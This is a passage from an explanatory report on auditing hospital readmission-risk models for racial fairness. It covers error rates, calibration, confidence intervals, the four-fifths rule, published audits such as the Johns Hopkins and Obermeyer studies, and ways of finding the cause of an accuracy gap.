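Suppose a fault halves every estimate for group B in the worked example, to 15% and 4%. The order of patients within the group doesn't change, so its AUC is still 0.69, higher than group A's. But nobody in group B reaches the 30% threshold, so the group's FNR rises from 28.6% to 100%. A calibration plot would reveal this fault. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, even a model that is well calibrated and has equal AUCs can rank people unfairly across groups.

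The AUC can also differ between groups when the predictions are equally correct for both. It is 0.66 for group A and 0.69 for group B because the two groups have different mixes of risk. Patients are harder to rank when their risks are similar.

Overall accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is even less useful when few patients return. In the example it is 79.6% for group A and 67.2% for group B, but it would rise to 87.6% and 83.2% if the hospital flagged nobody. Flagging nobody would also have produced far fewer errors than LACE in Wang and colleagues' Maryland data, where LACE misclassified 19% of discharges and 11.3% of patients returned. An unnecessary phone call lowers accuracy as much as a missed readmission does, and most patients don't return, so a model can have high accuracy and still offer little help.

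### How many readmissions an audit needs

The precision of an FNR depends on how many patients in the group were readmitted. If that number is *n*, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × √( FNR × (1 − FNR) / *n* )

With 350 readmissions and an FNR of 0.37, this is 0.05.

| Readmissions in the group | Discharges needed if 15% return | 95% interval for an FNR of 0.37 |
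|---|---|---|
| 35 | about 230 | 0.21–0.53 |
| 100 | about 670 | 0.28–0.46 |
| 350 | about 2,300 | 0.32–0.42 |
| 1,000 | about 6,700 | 0.34–0.40 |
| 3,500 | about 23,000 | 0.35–0.39 |

The gap between two groups' FNRs is less certain than either FNR. If each group has 350 readmissions, the gap is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so an observed gap of 5 points could reflect no real difference or one of 12 points. Auditors should calculate an interval for the gap itself. Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test, because with these numbers a gap of 8 points would be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

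Van Calster and colleagues mention early advice to test models on at least 100 to 200 events (here, readmissions). With 100 readmissions in a group, the FNR is still uncertain by 9 percentage points either way. The FPR is more precise because most patients aren't readmitted. Calibration plots need more data because each point uses only part of the group. With 2,300 patients in ten bins, a readmission rate of 30% in one bin is uncertain by about 6 points.

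The formula assumes that every stay is independent, but some patients have many stays. An auditor can allow for this with a bootstrap, which draws patients at random, with all their stays, and can draw the same patient more than once. The auditor draws as many patients as the original data contained, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of those gaps form the interval.

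Some auditors merge small groups into an "other" category to get larger samples. This can hide a problem in one of the groups, so adding more years of data is usually better if the model and the coding have not changed much.

### Repeating the audit by hospital

A health system can have a racial gap in accuracy even if none of its hospitals has one. Suppose a model misses 30% of returning patients at one hospital and 60% at another, whatever their race. If the first hospital treated 80% of the returning Black patients but only 20% of the returning white patients, the combined FNR is 36% for Black patients and 54% for white patients. The health system should then find out why the model works badly at the second hospital. Opposite gaps at two hospitals can also cancel out in the total.

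Wang and colleagues plotted the gaps in false negative and false positive rates for each hospital in Maryland and Florida. They then grouped hospitals by their share of Black patients and calculated a confidence interval for each group. The gaps varied widely between hospitals that used the same model.

Chance accounts for some of this variation. A hospital with 35 readmissions of Black patients can't measure the false negative rate for those patients to within 15 percentage points. If an auditor checks 40 hospitals using 95% intervals, about two will appear to have a gap even if none does. An audit can reduce this problem by pulling estimates for small hospitals towards the average, as the HRRP regression does.

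### The four-fifths rule and other pass marks

Some audits use a threshold to decide whether a gap is acceptable. The best known is the four-fifths rule, from American hiring guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, it is a warning sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer hires 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8. The guidelines make allowances for small numbers.

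*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) restated the rule as a measure for machine learning, and the measure later spread to software for checking fairness. In *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Ahmed (2026) describes a study that applied the measure to models of readmission after colorectal cancer surgery and counted ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as fair.

The rule compares how often a model flags each group and ignores who is readmitted, so it can't measure accuracy. The model in the worked example fails the rule badly, with a ratio of 0.5, even though all its estimates are right. If the hospital instead flagged 200 patients in each group, choosing the high-risk patients in group A but only low-risk patients in group B, the ratio would be 1. But the hospital would have flagged only 16 of the 168 patients in group B who were readmitted.

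The result also depends on which prediction counts as favourable. If a model flags 10% of one group and 15% of another, the ratio of the flagged rates is 0.67, which fails the test, but the ratio of the unflagged rates is 85 ÷ 90, or 0.94, which passes. Readmission models usually flag a minority of patients, so an auditor who treats "low risk" as the favourable result will pass almost any of them. But being flagged is the favourable result when it brings extra care.

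The rule isn't a legal test of discrimination either. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination, and that courts give more weight to statistical significance. Its use in hiring may also end. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the National Law Review, the federal agency that enforces this law planned to withdraw them, effective January 2027.

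A limit on the gap in false negative rates (FNRs) takes outcomes into account, but the choice of limit still needs a reason. If one model has FNRs of 5% and 8% for two racial groups, and another has FNRs of 60% and 70%, the first has the smaller difference (3 points versus 10) but the larger ratio (1.6 versus 1.17). Which model the limit favours therefore depends on whether it applies to the difference or the ratio.

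Small samples also make a model more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a model's true false negative rate (FNR) is 37% for both groups, and the larger group has 3,500 readmissions in the audit. If the smaller group has 350 readmissions, there is about a 6% chance that the measured gap will exceed 5 percentage points. If the smaller group has only 100, the chance is about 31%.

A hospital can base its limit on how the gap would affect patients. In a group with 350 readmissions, a 5-point gap means 17 or 18 more of the readmitted patients go without transitional care than if the FNRs were equal. If that care prevents one readmission in ten, the gap leads to about two extra readmissions, which the hospital can weigh against the cost of closing it.

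Wang and colleagues think exact equality is too strict a goal and suggest using the gaps between racial groups to choose between models. This avoids part of the problem with pass marks, because each group's readmission rate is the same for all models tested on the same patients. The comparison is fair as long as each model flags the same number of patients.

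## What audits of readmission models have found

In a well-known case, commercial software for choosing patients for extra care gave the same risk score to white patients and to sicker Black patients. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022), this cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Ahmed explains that the software predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. A model that predicts readmission may go wrong in other ways, though this case is largely why many people expect such models to miss more Black patients than white patients.

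For years there was little evidence either way. The researchers who developed the checklist found no validation study of LACE, the HOSPITAL score or two other common tools that compared Black and white patients. Some of them then made the comparison themselves and found the opposite of what they had assumed.

### The Johns Hopkins audit

Wang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, used the records of 10.6 million adult discharges between 2016 and 2019, 1.9 million in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida. The records cover more than 97% of discharges in each state, regardless of who paid. They track patients across hospitals within each state, so a return to a different hospital in the same state still counts as a readmission. The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the statewide error rates. The data are now seven to ten years old.

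The team tested three tools. They used LACE with its usual cut-off of 10. The billing data had no blood results, so they dropped haemoglobin and sodium from the HOSPITAL score and lowered its high-risk cut-off from 7 to 5. They ran the Medicare hospital-wide measure twice, first with its published weights and then after refitting the weights on half of the patients, which they call retraining.

In Maryland, 11.1% of white patients and 12.8% of Black patients had an unplanned readmission. In Florida the rates were 13.9% and 17.1%.

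| Model and state | FNR, white | FNR, Black | FPR, white | FPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| Medicare, published weights, Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| Medicare, published weights, Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
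| Medicare, retrained, Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| Medicare, retrained, Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

In all eight comparisons, the model missed a larger share of white patients who were readmitted and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients who weren't. The FNR gap ranged from 5 to 18 percentage points and the FPR gap from 2 to 13. Some gaps differ by a point from the table because they were calculated before rounding. Patients from the poorest quarter of zip codes also had lower FNRs and higher FPRs than other patients, though those gaps were mostly smaller.

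The models ranked patients by readmission risk at least as accurately among Black patients as among white patients. In Maryland, the retrained Medicare measure had an AUC of 0.74 for both groups. In Florida, its AUC was 0.72 for Black patients and 0.68 for white patients.

These gaps are small compared with the share of returning patients that the two point scores missed overall. LACE and the HOSPITAL score each missed at least 59% of them in both racial groups, so a hospital using either would fail to flag most of the people it wants to help.

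### Flagged Black patients returned more often

The FNRs and PPVs give different impressions of whether the models favour Black patients. The FNRs suggest that they do, because Black patients who are going to return are more likely to be flagged. Wang and colleagues did not report PPVs, but we can calculate them from their other figures. In Maryland, 12.8% of Black patients returned and LACE flagged 37% of those, or 4.7% of all Black patients. LACE flagged 18.6% of Black patients in total, so about a quarter of those it flagged returned. The same method gives the other figures below.

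| Share who returned | Flagged, white | Flagged, Black | Not flagged, white | Not flagged, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 24% | 25% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LACE, Florida | 27% | 32% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 24% | 28% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 29% | 38% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

Among both flagged and unflagged patients, Black patients were readmitted more often than white patients. If a hospital took the high false positive rate to mean that LACE flags Black patients too readily, and raised the threshold for them, it would withhold help from people who return at least as often as the white patients it still flags.

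These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the tools exaggerate Black patients' risk. But they don't prove that the scores underestimate it, because flagged Black patients may have had higher scores on average, with more scores of 15 and fewer of 10. The paper does not report readmission rates by race at each score, which would settle the question.

### The effect of retraining

Refitting the Medicare measure on local patients narrowed the racial gaps in its error rates. In Maryland, the gap in false negative rates fell from 10 percentage points to 5, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 11 to 4. In Florida, the false negative gap fell from 18 points to 13, and the false positive gap fell from 13 to 8.

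Some of the improvement in Maryland may have come from a change of threshold, because racial gaps in error rates depend on how many patients a model flags. The team used the Youden index to pick a new threshold for each version. Judging from the error rates, the published version flagged about half of Maryland's medical patients and the retrained one about 38%. The Florida result is better evidence for retraining, because the share flagged changed much less, from about 40% to 36%. There, the retrained model missed fewer white patients (41% instead of 47%) and raised fewer false alarms among Black patients (38% instead of 47%), while the share of Black patients it missed stayed at 28%.

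Retraining brought the error rates for Black and white patients closer together but widened the gap between their average predicted risks. With the published weights, the average predicted risk for Black patients was 5% higher than for white patients in Maryland and 7% higher in Florida. After retraining, it was 12% higher in Maryland and 19% higher in Florida. A hospital therefore can't judge a model's racial gap in accuracy by comparing average scores.

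Wang and colleagues did not retrain LACE or the HOSPITAL score, since hospitals use both as they are. They also did not test any machine learning models.

### Differences between hospitals

The gaps in error rates between Black and white patients varied widely from hospital to hospital. With LACE and the published Medicare measure, most Maryland hospitals had a higher false negative rate for white patients and a higher false positive rate for Black patients, so differences in which hospitals the two groups use do not fully explain the statewide gap. The gaps varied more among Florida's hospitals, and more of those hospitals had very large ones.

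The team then grouped hospitals by the share of their patients who were Black. Both gaps shrank towards zero as this share rose, most clearly in Maryland hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals with more than 50% Black patients, the gaps for LACE and the HOSPITAL score reversed. The gaps for the two Medicare versions widened again in Florida hospitals with more than 60% Black patients, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such hospitals. The groups also overlap, because hospitals with at least 20% Black patients include all those with at least 50%, so the points on the chart are not fully independent evidence of a trend.

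Maryland's hospitals with more than 70% Black patients were in poor neighbourhoods, and their white and Black patients returned at similar, above-average rates. This fits the national Medicare finding that patients of either race return to hospital more often after a stay at a minority-serving hospital. An auditor looking only at error rates would rank these Maryland hospitals among the fairest in the state, but their small racial gaps did not mean that they provided good care.

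### The researchers' warning

Wang and colleagues caution against reading the higher false negative rate for white patients in the usual way, as a sign that hospitals miss more chances to help them. White patients in these data had fewer chronic illnesses, shorter stays and lower readmission rates. The researchers suggest that white patients may use hospitals more readily, even when their risk is low, which would produce readmissions that a model is unlikely to predict.

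A high false positive rate among Black patients could make their follow-up seem wasted and lead a hospital to cut it back. But some patients counted as false positives may have needed readmission and not received it. Others may have been readmitted in another state, which the data would not show. The researchers note that many Maryland patients seek care in neighbouring states.

The study does not test any of these explanations. Unequal error rates can also arise when every risk estimate is correct, because one group has more high-risk patients. LACE gives points for long stays and chronic illness, and Black patients had more of both. It would therefore flag more of them even if patients of both races used hospitals in the same way.

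### Problems in the audit's reporting

Several of the paper's other claims are less well supported than its error rates. Its Brier scores seem to measure misclassification instead of calibration, and its fit tests are evidence against the excellent fit it reports. The abstract calls the HOSPITAL score the best calibrated, but its Brier scores are the lowest largely because it flags the fewest people. According to the paper's discussion, the study did not evaluate calibration.

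The comparison between models is also uneven. The team ran LACE and the HOSPITAL score on all discharges but the Medicare measure only on medical patients, who made up 38% of discharges in Maryland and 30% in Florida. They then compared the retrained measure's predictions for medical patients with the readmission rate for all patients, including surgical ones, and concluded that the measure overestimated risk. For LACE, they compared the share of patients flagged with the share readmitted. The share flagged depends on the cut-off, so this comparison doesn't test whether the predicted risks are accurate.

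One audit concluded that the HOSPITAL score and the retrained Medicare measure had the least racial bias in Maryland. But the HOSPITAL score flagged about 12% of all patients there, while the retrained measure flagged about three times that share of medical patients, so comparing their racial gaps doesn't show which would be fairer in a hospital with a fixed number of nurses.

One of the P-values must be a mistake or come from a test that the paper doesn't describe. The paper gives P = 0.41 for the 10-point gap in LACE's FNR in Maryland, which would mean that the gap could easily be due to chance. But with roughly 115,000 readmissions of white patients and 80,000 of Black patients, the gap is more than 40 times its standard error. The HOSPITAL score has a smaller gap in Maryland, with a P-value below 0.001.

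The description of the reversal in Florida is garbled too. It contrasts hospitals where Black patients had a lower false negative rate with hospitals where white patients had a higher one, which is the same thing.

None of this undermines the statewide false negative and false positive rates, which come from simple counts. The direction of the gaps in Maryland and Florida is well established for these three tools.

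### A Boston model with almost no gap

An audit from April 2026 found almost no difference between Black and white patients. Adisa tested the LightGBM model, with a threshold of about 23%, on 62,285 stays at the Boston hospital. Of those stays, 18% ended in readmission.

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Stays | AUC | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 0.689 | 38.6% | 28.5% |
| Black | 11,299 | 0.694 | 38.7% | 28.6% |
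| Hispanic | 3,537 | 0.684 | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 0.683 | 37.2% | 29.3% |
| Other or unknown | 4,119 | 0.690 | 40.5% | 28.9% |

The largest gaps between racial groups were 0.011 in AUC and 0.034 (before rounding) in false negative rate. Both were well below the limits above which Adisa planned to correct the model, which were 0.05 for AUC and 0.10 for false negative rate.

The gap in false negative rate between Asian patients and those of other or unknown race could easily be due to chance. If Asian patients returned at the average rate, about 350 of their stays ended in readmission, and the gap is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The gap between Black and white patients is uncertain by only about 2.4 points, so the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap as large as any in the Johns Hopkins audit.

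However, the FNR also hardly changed with age or insurance. It was 38.9% for patients aged 18 to 50, 37.6% for those over 85, and between 37% and 41% for every type of insurance. This is surprising, because groups with different readmission rates usually have different FNRs at a shared threshold. Adisa reports neither the readmission rate nor the FPR for any of these groups, so readers can't tell whether the groups were unusually similar.

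Two features of the study may help explain why its result differs from the Johns Hopkins one. All the patients came from a single hospital, which removes differences between hospitals. The model also includes race as a predictor, unlike LACE, the HOSPITAL score and the Medicare measure. Adisa did not report results for a version without race, so the effect of including race on the gap is unknown.

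### Three audits of surgical patients

Models for surgical patients have given less consistent results. *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer* (Lucas, Schootman and colleagues, 2024) used a national surgical registry to predict readmission for 112,077 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery between 2012 and 2020. It compared logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model. The AUC, false negative rate and false positive rate all differed significantly between racial groups in every model.

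Black patients had a higher false positive rate than white patients in some of the models, which matches the Johns Hopkins pattern. The models had a more consistent problem with patients whose race was recorded as "other", who made up 5.6% of the total. These patients had the lowest false positive rate in all four models and a higher false negative rate than Black patients in three, so those three models were less likely to flag them than Black patients, whether or not they were readmitted. The models met the four-fifths rule for Black and white patients and failed it only for this group. According to Ahmed, the neural network did best on that test. The researchers caution that some patients in the group may have had their race misclassified.

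That makes the result hard to act on, because "other" is not a community that a hospital could contact or study. Another 18% of patients had no recorded race, about twice as many as were recorded as Black.

*Development and Fairness Assessment of Machine Learning Models for Predicting 30-Day Readmission* (Khosla, Ganiyani and colleagues, 2025) used the same registry to study 23,843 patients who had lung cancer surgery, of whom 7.5% were readmitted. The best model had an equalized odds difference of 0.333. This measure is the larger of the FNR and FPR gaps between the groups that differ most. The 33-point gap must be in the FNR, because most patients were not readmitted and the share flagged differed by only 3 percentage points between groups.

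The gap probably came from too few patients to be alarming. The data included about 690 Hispanic patients (2.9% of the total). At the average rate, only about 50 of them would have been readmitted, and even fewer of those would have been in the test data. In a group of three, one patient could produce a difference of exactly one third. The researchers say that the model flagged Hispanic patients disproportionately and may have missed risk in other groups, but they report no false negative rates for any group in their conference abstract.

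They then added fairness constraints, which push a model towards treating groups alike. They report that this balanced the share of patients flagged, which now ranged from 0.51% to 3.50% across racial groups. But the gap between groups was still 3 points. And since 7.5% of patients are readmitted, a model that flags no more than 3.5% must miss at least half of the readmissions.

The third surgical study, *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), demonstrates an auditing tool, EquiLense, more than it tests a readmission model. For each patient in one group, EquiLense finds patients in another group with a similar age, illnesses and type of surgery, and averages the absolute difference in their predicted risks. If similar patients get different predictions mainly when their race differs, an auditor should find out why.

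In the version posted in April 2026, the team applied EquiLense to 59,047 surgical patients aged 50 or over at a large academic medical centre. Their main model predicted delirium after surgery. On average, predictions for white patients differed by 7.4 points from those for similar white patients, and by 11.9 points from those for similar Asian patients. Removing race from the predictors reduced most of these differences. The researchers say the readmission model showed similar trends, but give no figures by race for it.

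The readmission model could hardly have supported such figures, because it had an AUC of 0.61 and identified only 2% of the patients who were readmitted. Its accuracy was 91%, but a model that flagged nobody would score about the same, since only 8.8% of patients were readmitted. The test set held a fifth of the patients. About 1,000 of them were readmitted, and the model identified roughly 20. Only 3.2% of the patients were Black, so it probably identified at most one Black patient who was readmitted. Xu and colleagues note that they built the models for demonstration and did not optimise them for clinical use.

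More generally, the method doesn't account for who was readmitted, so it can't show which of two different predictions was more accurate. It also doesn't account for the direction of each difference, so it would give the same result whether a model overestimated or underestimated Asian patients' risks.

### A statewide study in New York

In *Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness*, Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha of George Mason University also studied a whole state, using 1.95 million hospital stays by 1.35 million adults in New York in 2016. They fitted several kinds of model to age, sex, race, ethnicity, diagnoses and procedures, and all the models had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.70.

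Black patients were more likely to return, with an odds ratio of 1.3. The AUC was 0.68 for white patients, 0.72 for Hispanic patients, 0.73 for Native American patients and 0.74 for Asian patients. The study gives no AUC for Black patients. As in Florida, the models ranked white patients by risk less well than they ranked the other three groups. A higher AUC can also come from a wider spread of risk within a group, so the predictions for Asian patients weren't necessarily more accurate.

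Shih and colleagues report no FNR, FPR or calibration for any racial group, so their evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the models pass on existing disparities but that "no additional bias is added". A model could have exactly these AUCs while underestimating every Black patient's risk by half. Shih and colleagues did find most of the models poorly calibrated overall, and they judged all of them unusable in practice.

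### Psychiatric, intensive-care and diabetes audits

The earlier audits of particular patient groups are smaller, and two of them contain figures that don't add up.

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, predicted psychiatric readmission from the clinical notes of 3,202 patients at a New England hospital between 2011 and 2015. They used logistic regression on the 5,000 most frequent words, repeated the training and testing 50 times, and compared the share of patients misclassified in each group. The error rate was highest for Black patients, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant.

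The study was too small to rule out a real racial gap. Its error rate also combines missed readmissions with false alarms, so even a significant result would not have shown which error Black patients faced more often. The error rate did differ significantly by insurance and was highest for privately insured patients. They were also readmitted more often than publicly insured patients, which by itself tends to raise this error rate.

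The notes of white patients contained more about anxiety and chronic pain, while those of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients contained more about psychosis. A model that uses notes can therefore pick up information related to race even without the patient's recorded race.

In *Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database*, Raza (2023) audited a neural network on about 6,500 intensive-care stays. The stays came from an older version of the Boston database and were chosen so that half ended in readmission. The false negative rate was 12% for white patients, 2% for Black and Hispanic patients, and zero for Asian patients. The false positive rate was 35% for white patients and 27% for Black patients.

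If these figures are right, the model made both kinds of error less often for Black patients. But Raza gives the ratio of the two FPRs as 0.76 and interprets this as a higher false positive rate for Black patients. The table also conflicts with the paper's overall results. The network found 81% of readmissions, for an overall FNR of 19%, yet no ethnic group in the table has an FNR above 12%. An overall rate has to lie between the lowest and highest group rates, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from different data.

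Al-Zanbouri, Sharma and Raza (2024), in *Equity in Healthcare*, studied diabetes using records from 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. They removed everyone with no recorded readmission, which eliminated more than half of the records and left 45,715. The models therefore had to separate people who came back within 30 days from people who came back later. A hospital can't use such a model at discharge, because the hospital doesn't yet know who will come back at all.

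All four methods had almost the same error rates for Black and white patients. The boosted-tree model had an FNR of 30% for Black patients and 32% for white patients, with an FPR of 5% for both. The largest difference in FPR was 2 points, for the neural network. That network made more errors for Hispanic patients than for white patients, with an FNR of 39% compared with 30% and an FPR of 11% compared with 6%, though Hispanic patients made up only 2% of the records.

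This study's figures also conflict. The boosted-tree model's overall recall of 99.8% implies a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2%, but its FNRs for the two largest racial groups are around 30%. The group figures also imply that about half of the patients in the comparison returned within 30 days, although the data had about three later returns for each one in that period. The researchers may have balanced the classes before testing. Both this study and Raza's are weak evidence.

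### Vendor models and a check of calibration

Some hospitals use the readmission model that comes with their record system instead of building their own. Published comparisons of these models' accuracy by race are hard to find, and studies that mention race tend to give it only a line or two.

Duke makes daily use of a vendor model that comes with Epic, its record system. The model's developers derived it from the data of four hospitals. It scores every patient from 0 to 100, updates the score every four hours, and colours it red, yellow or green using thresholds the hospital chooses. The model is proprietary, so the Duke team was not allowed to list its variables or their weights in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring*.

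This secrecy makes a gap harder to explain, but it doesn't prevent an audit. A hospital that has stored its patients' scores, outcomes and recorded race can calculate every measure of accuracy without knowing how the model works. It would need to do its own audit, because the same model will have different error rates at a hospital with different thresholds.

*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) checks the calibration by race of a population health model that predicts a related outcome, emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. The training data had equal numbers of patients with and without these events, so the predicted risks were much too high for everyone. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic patients were hospitalized more often than white patients.

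The paper describes this as slightly better calibration for Black and Hispanic patients, since their actual readmission rates were closer to the inflated predictions. That is true, but it would put them at a disadvantage on a shared list ranked by score. When a Black patient has a higher actual risk than a white patient with the same score, the model ranks the Black patient too low.

### How the results compare

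The table gives the gap in error rates between Black and white patients, in percentage points. A minus sign means the rate is lower for Black patients, and a dash means there is no usable figure.

| Audit | Patients or stays | FNR gap | FPR gap | Other results by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, LACE | 10.6 million | −10 to −11 | +5 | AUC similar |
| Wang and colleagues, HOSPITAL | 10.6 million | −7 to −12 | +2 | AUC higher for Black patients |
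| Wang and colleagues, Medicare, published weights | 3.4 million | −10 to −18 | +11 to +13 | AUC higher for Black patients |
| Wang and colleagues, Medicare, retrained | 1.7 million | −5 to −13 | +4 to +8 | AUC equal in Maryland, higher for Black patients in Florida |
| Adisa | 62,285 | +0.1 | – | Largest FNR gap 3.4, between Asian and other or unknown |
| Lucas and colleagues | 112,077 | – | Above zero in some models | Lowest FPR in the "other" group |
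| Khosla and colleagues | 23,843 | – | – | Gap of 33 points between two groups, probably from very few patients |
| Xu and colleagues | 59,047 | – | – | No readmission figures by race |
| Shih and colleagues | 1.95 million | – | – | AUC lower for white than for Hispanic, Native American and Asian patients |
| Chen and colleagues | 3,202 | – | – | Overall error highest for Black patients, not significant |
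| Raza | About 6,500 | −10 | −8 | Figures inconsistent |
| Al-Zanbouri and colleagues | 45,715 | −2 to 0 | 0 to +2 | Higher errors for Hispanic patients in some models |

None of the audits with a usable figure found a clearly higher false negative rate (FNR) for Black patients. The FNR was much higher for white patients in Maryland and Florida, and about the same for both groups in Boston. The Maryland and Florida results cover nearly every hospital in those states but concern older tools that leave out race, while the Boston result comes from a newer model at one hospital.

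A model can have a lower FNR for Black patients and still underestimate their risk. Flagged Black patients in Maryland and Florida returned at least as often as flagged white patients, and the population health model ranked Black patients too low. In Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues' diabetes study, Black patients at nonprofit hospitals returned 10% more often than a model fitted to white patients predicted. These results all suggest that models underestimate Black patients' risk, but none directly tests a readmission tool's calibration. No audit in the table soundly compares predicted and actual readmission rates for each racial group.

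The results for Hispanic patients conflict more clearly. The lung cancer model flagged them too often, and the diabetes neural network produced more false positives and more false negatives for them. The New York models ranked Hispanic patients by risk more accurately than white patients, and the Boston model performed about as well for Hispanic patients as for everyone else. Except for the New York study, these findings are based on small numbers of Hispanic patients.

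Other groups have received even less attention. The only accuracy figure for Native American patients is the AUC from New York. Xu and colleagues had 166 Native American patients, 32 of them in the test data, and 432 Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The Johns Hopkins data include nearly 1.8 million discharges of patients recorded as neither Black nor white, but the paper gives no error rates for these patients. Florida, which has a large Hispanic population, accounts for 1.6 million of those discharges. Larger samples would not be enough without more accurate records of race. According to Ahmed, American healthcare databases misclassify race most often for Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Hispanic patients.

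## Explaining an accuracy gap and choosing a remedy

A model can miss more patients of one race than another for several reasons, and a remedy for the wrong cause can do harm. Error rates don't show which cause is responsible. Wang and colleagues consider fairness measures useful as a routine check, but not enough to explain a gap or justify a change in policy.

### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | How to check | First remedy to consider |
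|---|---|---|
| One group has more high-risk patients | Reweight the groups to the same mix of risk and see whether the gap disappears | None, or help for more patients |
| Too few patients from one group in the training data | Retrain with the larger group cut to the same size | More data |
| Incomplete medical histories | Compare patients the hospital has known for years with newcomers | Records from other hospitals |
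| Unrecorded returns to other hospitals | Link a sample of patients to statewide or insurance data | Better outcome data |
| Differences between hospitals | Repeat the audit within each hospital | Local retraining |
| An outcome that records use of care instead of need | Compare the health of patients who have the same score | A different outcome |

The mix of risk is worth checking first, because if it explains the whole gap, the model may have no error to fix. Sometimes a single variable explains the gap. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* describes a model that identified a larger share of high-risk white people than of high-risk Black people. When the researchers matched the two groups by age, the shares were 41.6% and 40.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Matching by age did not remove the gap between white and Asian people (40.0% and 26.4%), so that gap must have another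 cause as well. The figure for Asian people is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 15% to 38%.

If few of the training stays come from one group, the model mostly learns the patterns of other patients. To test for this, developers can discard white patients at random until there are as many Black patients as white patients, then retrain the model. If accuracy for white patients falls to about the level for Black patients, a shortage of data probably caused the gap. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a version of this test on a model for Medicaid patients. White patients had made up 40% of the data, and the developers retrained the model with fewer of them to see whether this reduced racial bias in its predictions.

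Fragmented care, in which a patient uses several unconnected hospitals and clinics, can make a model's risk score too low because admissions to other hospitals are missing from the predictors. If the model underestimates risk for Black patients who are new to the hospital but not for Black patients who have used its clinics for years, missing history is a likely cause.

The other error is in the recorded outcome, and it can make an audit misleading. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups are readmitted to any hospital, but 10% of the first group's readmissions and 30% of the second group's are to other hospitals. The original hospital then records readmission rates of 18% and 14%. If the groups are the same size and the model's inputs don't distinguish them, it predicts 16% for everyone. The audit shows the model underestimating risk in the first group and overestimating it in the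 second, although it underestimates both by four points. The hospital can't discover this from its own records.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

A model can also predict the wrong outcome, even when that outcome is recorded perfectly. The commercial software that gave the same score to white patients and sicker Black patients had this problem. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the software's inputs and predictions, the outcome it predicted, and separate data on patients' health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these.

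The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra nursing and appointments, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

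The software was nevertheless accurate at its task of predicting the next year's medical costs. At the median score, care over that year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurately predicting their costs meant underestimating how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients had trouble getting to appointments because of transport, work or childcare, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduced the care they received. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

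To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' decisions corrected little of this disparity, as Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score level.

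The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
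| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. However, the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, which was a drawback for anyone trying to save money.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the predicted outcome to an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same predictors and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

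### How far the cost study applies to readmission

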